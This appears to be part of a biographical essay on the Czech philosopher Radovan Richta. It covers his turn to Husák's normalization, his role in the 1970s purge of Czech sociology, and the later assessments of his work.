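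Zumr remembers that in the second half of 1968 some "prudent" colleagues began looking for a way back to the safety of the Party, some slowly and some quickly. He names none of them, so we can't tell from this when Richta changed sides. Others refused to give in. In December, Kalivoda led a group of Czech philosophers to a symposium in Yugoslavia on the theory of socialism.

The expanded third edition of *Civilization at the Crossroads* appeared in 1969. Sirůček notes that the team had strengthened the economic argument and added notes and a section modelling the course of the scientific and technological revolution. The preface dates from spring 1968, which suggests that the political wording was written before the invasion rather than as an act of persistence after it. The edition's publication shows that the authorities had not yet blocked the book. A survey of foreign reviews in the Czech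 sociological journal, *Zahraniční ohlasy na práci mezioborového týmu pro výzkum společenských a lidských souvislostí* (1969), still reported considerable interest abroad and high praise for the team's approach.

Richta's essays of 1969 are better evidence, though most of that evidence is in their titles and dates. The bibliography on Monoskop lists "Models of Socialism", published early in the year in the journal of the Australian Communist Party, and "Socialism and Critical Thinking", which appeared in Prague. Neither title suggests that he wanted to disown 1968. He also wrote an introduction to the Czech edition of the *Grundrisse* in 1969, although it was not published until 1971. In it he called Marx's critique of capital the foundation of all modern humanism, which he described as "the humanism of the struggle for the victory of socialism", a statement that either a reformer or a loyal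 supporter of the new regime could have written.

On 17 April 1969 Gustáv Husák replaced Dubček as Party leader. Less than two weeks later, four scientists from the Academy declared their support for Husák in *Rudé právo*. Míšková and colleagues identify them as the first Academy researchers to back the new leadership publicly and without reservation. All four worked in the life sciences, so Richta was not among them. In late May he was still dealing with the reception of his book in the West, and a discussion in Grenoble of the French translation led to another essay.

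In September the Central Committee withdrew its condemnation of the invasion, which it now praised as fraternal help. After that, nobody could hold high office and openly defend the view most reformers had taken in August 1968. In December the Academy's leaders and Party officials proposed measures to "consolidate" the institution politically.

*Voprosy filosofii*, the leading Soviet philosophy journal, published an article by Richta on the scientific and technological revolution and human development in its first two issues of 1970. This was the first clear sign that he was acceptable to the other side. The editors would hardly have given that much space to someone they regarded as a revisionist, and they had presumably accepted the article some time before. In March Richta became director of the new Institute for Philosophy and Sociology. That spring he also joined the Academy's presidium,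 its governing board. According to Sirůček, the official reason was that he was a prominent philosopher who had written on the scientific and technological revolution.

Richta probably changed sides in the second half of 1969, and the change was public by the spring of 1970. Two other leaders of the reform teams were punished that year. The Academy expelled Šik, who had emigrated, and Mlynář lost his Party membership.

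### Why he changed sides

Neither Zumr nor Voříšek cites a letter, diary or set of minutes in which Richta explains his decision. His son's remarks on the family's silence suggest that he may never have written an explanation down. Any account of his motives has to rely on what he wrote and did at other times.

His own writings best support conviction as his motive, at least for staying in the Party. If he still believed in 1969 that only a society moving towards communism could complete the scientific and technological revolution, he had a reason to keep working for a socialist state even under leaders he had not chosen. Míšková and colleagues write that the invasion convinced most reform communists in science and culture that democracy and communism could not be combined. Someone who drew that conclusion and still wanted communism might have given up on democracy.

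But Richta's writings also contain a strong argument against supporting normalization. According to Sirůček, Richta had warned that without democratic activity even the most principled attempts at a fairer society would end in "terrible discredit". By that standard normalization was a mistake, and conviction alone does not explain why he helped to carry it out.

Party discipline is another possible explanation. In 1951 Richta published an article in *Tvorba* called "Under the Banner of the Victorious Principles of Bolshevism", and two years later his dissertation on Masaryk followed the official line. But many future reformers had similar pasts. The historian Josef Macek also wrote for *Tvorba* in 1951, praising Stalin's work on linguistics, and he spent the 1970s and 1980s on short-term contracts. A habit of obedience may have made Richta's decision easier, but it can't be the whole explanation.

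He may also have wanted to save his research. The term that the Academy had approved for it in 1966 still had years to run. The new institute gave the scientific and technological revolution its own section, which fits this motive well but doesn't prove it, since the regime had its own reasons for keeping a subject that was respectable in Moscow and had made a Czech scholar famous abroad.

The evidence for ambition is of the same kind. Richta came out of the purge with a larger institute and a seat on the Academy's governing board, while people he had worked with lost their careers. But he had already become a director and a member of the Academy under Dubček, so he had also done well under the reformers. Zumr describes a director too busy with high politics to run his institute, which suggests that Richta wanted political influence. He may have wanted it for himself, or because he believed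 that his programme had no chance without the Party's support, and either motive would have led him to side with Husák in 1969.

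## Director of the Institute for Philosophy and Sociology, 1970–1983

### The merger and the purge

The Institute for Philosophy and Sociology replaced three abolished workplaces when it opened on 1 March 1970. One was the Philosophical Institute, which Richta already directed. The others were the Institute of Sociology, which Miloš Kaláb had led since it opened in 1965, and a smaller centre for the theory and methodology of science led by Ladislav Tondl. Jindřich Filipec, Richta's closest collaborator on *Civilization at the Crossroads*, became his deputy. Voříšek writes in his Monoskop entry that the new institute selectively took back staff from the old ones. He thinks Richta's presence at its head gave a semblance of continuity to a large and carefully planned purge.

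Party membership largely determined who stayed. In January 1970 the Central Committee announced an "exchange of Party cards", in which members had to justify their membership to a committee. The committee could issue a new card, strike the person off or, more severely, expel them. The historian Jiří Maňák, whom Míšková and colleagues quote, calls the interviews a ritual that formally justified verdicts prepared in advance.

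Emanuel Pecka's *Proces tzv. normalizace v české sociologii* (The Process of So-Called Normalization in Czech Sociology, 2011) gives figures for the Party organisation of the Institute of Sociology and the Academy's institute for public opinion research. By 1 November 1970 the committees had struck off 44.4 per cent of its members, expelled 33.2 per cent and recommended only 19.1 per cent for new cards. In the Academy as a whole, 787 of 2,040 members kept their cards, or nearly 39 per cent, about twice the sociologists' rate. The percentages cover Party members only and don't show how many people lost their jobs. Pecka took them from an internal analysis of philosophy and sociology at the Academy. Richta's institute produced analyses of this kind, so his own staff may have compiled the figures.

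Pecka explains the severity by noting that sociology had been a permitted discipline only since 1964. Most of the people who revived it connected their work with democratisation, and few of its leading scholars were willing to collaborate. He quotes a complaint in an internal report that the managers of the Institute of Sociology regarded professional research as their real commitment and would not declare a political position.

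A legal change of 19 March 1970 required all the Academy's researchers to sign new fixed-term contracts of at most four years. Míšková and colleagues note that such contracts are normal in research elsewhere. Under normalization, they made it easy for the Academy to remove anyone the Party committees had left in place, without giving a reason. Some contracts ran for only one or three months.

Jaroslav Klofáč, the first chairman of the Czechoslovak Sociological Society, was among the first to be removed, at the end of 1970. Kaláb lost his directorship and later worked in educational research. Pecka, who had taught at the Party's political college, was allowed only auxiliary jobs at Richta's institute and became a primary school teacher in 1977. He therefore writes as a victim of the purge, though he bases much of his article on Party documents. In January 1971 the Party leadership set up a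 central register of "right-wing opportunists" to keep them out of teaching, journalism and social research. Pecka names 24 sociologists on it, including himself, Klofáč and Pavel Machonin. The public opinion institute closed in 1972. Its director, Jaromíra Zapletalová, had the card index of its interviewers destroyed, as she had promised them, and officials called this sabotage.

### Party decisions and Richta's own acts

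Party bodies made most of the decisions behind the purge. The Central Committee ordered the exchange of cards, and its department for schools and science worked with the Academy's new leaders on the change in the law. Richta had no seat on the Academy's presidium when the merger took place. The Party leadership did not consider him for one until 22 May, when he was on a list of thirteen names drawn up by the Academy's new president, Jaroslav Kožešník. From January 1971 the Party also had the final say over directors, journal editors and the examination of dissertations.

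A director still had some choice about personnel changes, and obstructing them did not always end his career. Míšková and colleagues describe the case of Stanislav Šafrata, a physicist whom the Party put in charge of normalizing the Institute of Nuclear Research. The institute's Party committee soon accused him of obstructing personnel changes and demanded his immediate departure. He lost the directorship but went on working as a physicist at the Academy, where he later became deputy director of another institute. Physics was less exposed to political pressure than philosophy, and Richta might have been punished more severely for doing the same.

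On 3 March 1970, two days after the institute opened, *Rudé právo* printed the declaration "Our Path Is Leninism", which Richta had helped to write. Pecka says that everyone in the institute's management had to condemn the reformers publicly, so the declaration is better evidence of the side Richta had taken than of what he believed. Pecka also holds him responsible, as director, for ending the contracts of the people who had done most for Czech sociology, starting with Klofáč. This is probably fair, since the new law gave him the power to do so, but Pecka doesn't cite an order signed by Richta.

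The evidence is much stronger in the case of the sociologist Rudolf Battěk. On 9 November 1971 Richta sent Kožešník a report calling Battěk a representative of "right-wing and anti-socialist forces". Míšková and colleagues, who cite the report from the president's files, say that Richta wrote it on his own initiative and knew how serious the consequences could be. They call it sad testimony to the moral decline of an undoubtedly capable scholar. According to Pecka, Battěk was in prison from 1971 to 1974, the second of his three terms for alleged subversion. Neither source shows that Richta's report led to his imprisonment. But by November 1971 Richta already headed his institute and sat on the presidium, and if nobody had asked him for the report, he can't be excused as a director carrying out orders.

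### The speech of April 1973

In April 1973, Richta defended the purge at a national seminar for communists working in philosophy and sociology. His published speech, *O stranický přístup k vědecké práci* (For a Party Approach to Scholarly Work), denied that removing the "representatives of the right" had ended either discipline. He said the purge had cleared away obstacles to their growth and would continue. A group of French intellectuals had protested in *Le Monde* the year before and named Battěk as a victim. Richta replied that Battěk was a trained ballet master who had never written a scholarly work. He added that Battěk had been a leading figure in KAN, a political club for people outside the Party in 1968, and had rightly been called to account. According to Pecka's dates, Battěk was in prison when Richta spoke.

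The rest of the speech is about who can know society. Richta traced the errors of the 1960s to the belief that an individual scholar can survey the world from an independent position and judge it freely. Such a scholar, he argued, criticises everything except his own standpoint and forgets that it comes from his place in the struggle between classes. Richta found this mistake in Descartes, the empiricists and Kant, and later in phenomenology, existentialism and structuralism. Marxists who adopted it, he said, replaced a socialist society led by the Party with the "independent critical individual". In sociology they reduced society to a sum of individuals sorted by status, a charge obviously aimed at Machonin's research on social stratification.

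Richta proposed instead that the Party be the main subject of knowledge. He held that scholars should regard themselves and their work as part of the Party's effort to understand and change the world, and that the Party should therefore direct research.

Richta was right that scholars have social positions and often overlook how these affect their work, but he applied the point only to individuals. Party leaders also had social positions, with power and jobs to protect, and he gave no reason why their judgement should be less affected. His remedy would also make their mistakes harder to find, because a scholar who works under the Party's direction can't easily report that the Party is wrong.

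The speech broke sharply with his earlier writing. In 1968 his team had called for self-governing democracy and a humanist communism. Now he listed "democratisation" and "humanisation" among the slogans that revisionists used against socialism as it actually existed. One passage may be a discreet defence of his earlier work. Richta said that the years of building socialism had produced promising research projects, which would have been far more useful if right-wing pressure had not spoiled them. He didn't name any, but *Civilization at the Crossroads* fits the description.

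A year later, Ladislav Hrzal, chairman of the Academy's advisory board for philosophy and sociology, set out the official position in *Vývoj, současný stav a úkoly společenských věd v ČSSR* (The Development, Present State and Tasks of the Social Sciences in Czechoslovakia). Hrzal (1974) summarises a report that the Party's highest bodies had discussed, and contains the same objection to treating the individual as the basic subject of social knowledge. Richta was therefore expressing the Party line, and he may have helped to write it, since the report drew on specialist seminars held in 1973. Hrzal also names the main creators of the discredited "Czechoslovak model" of socialism, including Ota Šik, Kosík and Zdeněk Mlynář. He does not name Richta, although Richta had come first among those who wrote the Party's Long-Term Programme in 1968.

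### The letter about Julius Tomin

Around 1980 Richta wrote to a Professor Diemer, president of the international federation of philosophical societies, about the dissident philosopher Julius Tomin. The letter is known here from Tomin, who quotes parts of it in two blog posts and is not a neutral source. In the parts quoted in *4b Lasting repercussions of what happened thirty five years ago* (Tomin, 2015), Richta wrote that some Western newspapers presented Tomin as a distinguished philosopher whom the state had silenced. Richta called him "worth nothing in philosophy" and said that he had never published a scholarly book and that referees had rejected his one short manuscript for its negligible content.

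Tomin replies that he wrote a book on Descartes in the 1970s while working as a turbine operator in a Prague power station. In it he disputed the view that Descartes drafted his *Meditations* as early as 1629. He took the book to the Academy's publishing house, which refused even to have it assessed. It then came out in samizdat, the illegal circulation of typescripts, on the recommendation of Jan Patočka and Kosík.

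Richta also wrote that other candidates had beaten Tomin in competitions for academic posts, and that Tomin had been offered a respectable job as a translator. In *4a Lasting repercussions of what happened thirty five years ago*, Tomin says that he never entered one. He believes the job Richta meant was an offer from two secret policemen in 1978 of good money to translate Plato. He told them he would gladly accept the offer from the Institute of Philosophy but not from the police.

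Without the whole letter, we cannot check Tomin's quotations or be sure that Richta meant the police offer. But the argument Tomin attributes to him closely resembles the one he used against Battěk in 1973. In both cases he answered a foreign protest about persecution by belittling the victim's publications. This was unfair coming from a member of the Academy's presidium, since the Academy's publisher had, by Tomin's account, rejected Tomin's book unread.

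### Research with Soviet partners

According to Hrzal, the Party's tasks for philosophy and sociology included studying the prospects of the scientific and technological revolution under socialism, social forecasting and criticising Western theories. Richta worked on all of these until his death, often with Soviet colleagues. He edited *Man – Science – Technology* (1973) with Bonifaty Kedrov and another Soviet philosopher, and it appeared in Czech, Russian and English. In the early 1980s he and S. R. Mikulinsky edited *Socialism and Science*, which won a joint prize from the Soviet and Czechoslovak academies. Míšková and colleagues do not consider it scholarly literature but find it interesting as a document of its time.

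Richta's main Western targets were theories of post-industrial society, in which knowledge and services replace manufacturing at the centre of the economy. Voříšek's entry on Monoskop describes him as trying to prove these theories false or malicious. They were awkwardly close to his own, since he and the Western theorists expected much the same economy and disagreed mainly about whether capitalism could produce it. Sirůček reports that some writers count Richta and the French sociologist Alain Touraine among the first to use the term "post-industrial society". Sirůček himself applies the term to Richta's thought in *The scientific and technical revolution and post-industrial socialism by Radovan Richta*, an article for the centenary of Richta's birth.

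In the 1960s Richta's team had treated the contest between capitalism and socialism as one that socialism could lose. After 1970, in Voříšek's account, Richta considered it settled in socialism's favour. In a 1972 book, he and Filipec wrote that socialism's strength had lain from the beginning in common ownership, which united the efforts of all working people. With this change, Richta's theory lost most of its critical force. The earlier version had given socialist governments a standard they could fail to meet, but if socialism had already won, Richta no longer had grounds for telling the Party to change anything.

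In 1980 the institute published *Czechoslovakia 2000*, a forecast by Richta and others of how socialist society would develop by the end of the century. The Party lost power in 1989. Few forecasters anywhere predicted this, and an official institute could hardly have published such a prediction. But because Richta and his colleagues had to assume that the regime would survive, readers could not use the forecast to judge how secure it was.

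### Honours, illness and the last notes

The Academy gave Richta its Palacký medal for the social sciences in 1974, made him a full academician in 1977 and awarded him its gold medal for services to science and humanity in 1982. The state gave him an order for his part in socialist construction, in 1979 according to Monoskop or 1980 according to Sirůček, and the Order of Labour in 1983. He also spoke often abroad and gave a main paper at the World Congress of Sociology in Toronto in 1974.

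Voříšek states as fact that Charles University made Richta a professor in 1982. Sirůček heard from people who remembered the period that the professorship was honorary, but he could not confirm this. The university told him only that Richta had not received an honorary doctorate, which doesn't show whether he was made a professor. Without a letter of appointment, the professorship remains unconfirmed.

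At the end of the 1970s Richta fell seriously ill again. Tibor Vaško, a computer specialist who had met him in the sanatorium twenty years earlier, recalled that the illness did not reduce his appetite for work. In the spring of 1983, when he was dying, Richta wrote by hand some theses for a book to be called *Outlines of a New Civilisation*. Vaško described them as almost shorthand, but very clear.

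In the passages that Sirůček reproduces, Richta returns to the subject of his 1963 pamphlets. He writes that socialism has to do more than distribute goods differently; it has to make work a means of developing everyone's abilities. Unless it gives millions of people this new way of fulfilling themselves, it "will not be able to win convincingly". He concedes that capitalism can use the scientific and technological revolution and will take from it whatever gives it an advantage. In his view, capitalism's weakness was once poverty and is now dissatisfaction with work and life, along with global problems.

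When Richta wrote these private notes, he was still a convinced communist and still thought that capitalism could not solve its problems. For ten years he had publicly treated the victory of socialism as decided, but in the notes he again made it conditional on what socialism did for people at work. The notes are too brief to show whether he had doubted the official version all along or had begun to doubt it only when he was ill.

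Richta died in Prague on 21 July 1983, aged fifty-nine. His son Karel told Sirůček that he was sorry his father had not been able to continue his work longer. He added that death had perhaps been a release, because his father did not believe that everything new made life better.

### Three judgements

The Czech sociological journal published its obituary of Richta, *Za Radovanem Richtou* (1983), under the regime he had served. It describes him as a revolutionary of the social sciences who had always fought for the Party's policy, and as "a communist, scientist and good man". It treats *Civilization at the Crossroads* and the later books with Soviet scholars as parts of a single life's work. This is fair, since Richta kept his subject, his closest colleague and his belief in communism after the 1960s. The obituary does not mention 1968 or the sociologists who had disappeared from the profession.

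Voříšek could accept everything they say about Richta's loyalty, because it is part of his complaint. His harshest charge, in his entry on Monoskop, is that Richta "actively participated" in efforts to deny the best results of the 1960s, which he had earlier supported, and to suppress the people responsible for them. The report on Battěk and the speech of 1973 support the word "actively". The charge that he denied those results applies more to other people's work than to his own. Richta attacked the kind of sociology Machonin practised and philosophy Kosík wrote, but the obituary shows that *Civilization at the Crossroads* could still be praised in an official journal in the year he died.

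Richta's admirers care more about the ideas. Vaško remembered a widely read and likeable man whose work kept him steady through terrible illness. Valenčík, in his preface to Sirůček's book, points out that the British writer Paul Mason drew similar conclusions from Marx's *Grundrisse* in *Postcapitalism* (2015), almost fifty years after Richta's team. Sirůček calls Richta a utopian Marxist, without meaning it as an insult, and admits that history has been moving away from Richta's hopes. But he thinks the central idea, human development as an end in itself, is still worth having.

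They can reasonably reply to Voříšek that nothing Richta did as director makes an argument from 1963 false. They can also answer the obituary, because a reader can adopt the idea of human development without the Party's policy. But an account of Richta's lasting value includes only the work he was able to do. Klofáč and Kosík also had ideas, and in the 1970s they had no place in the institute where Richta developed his.
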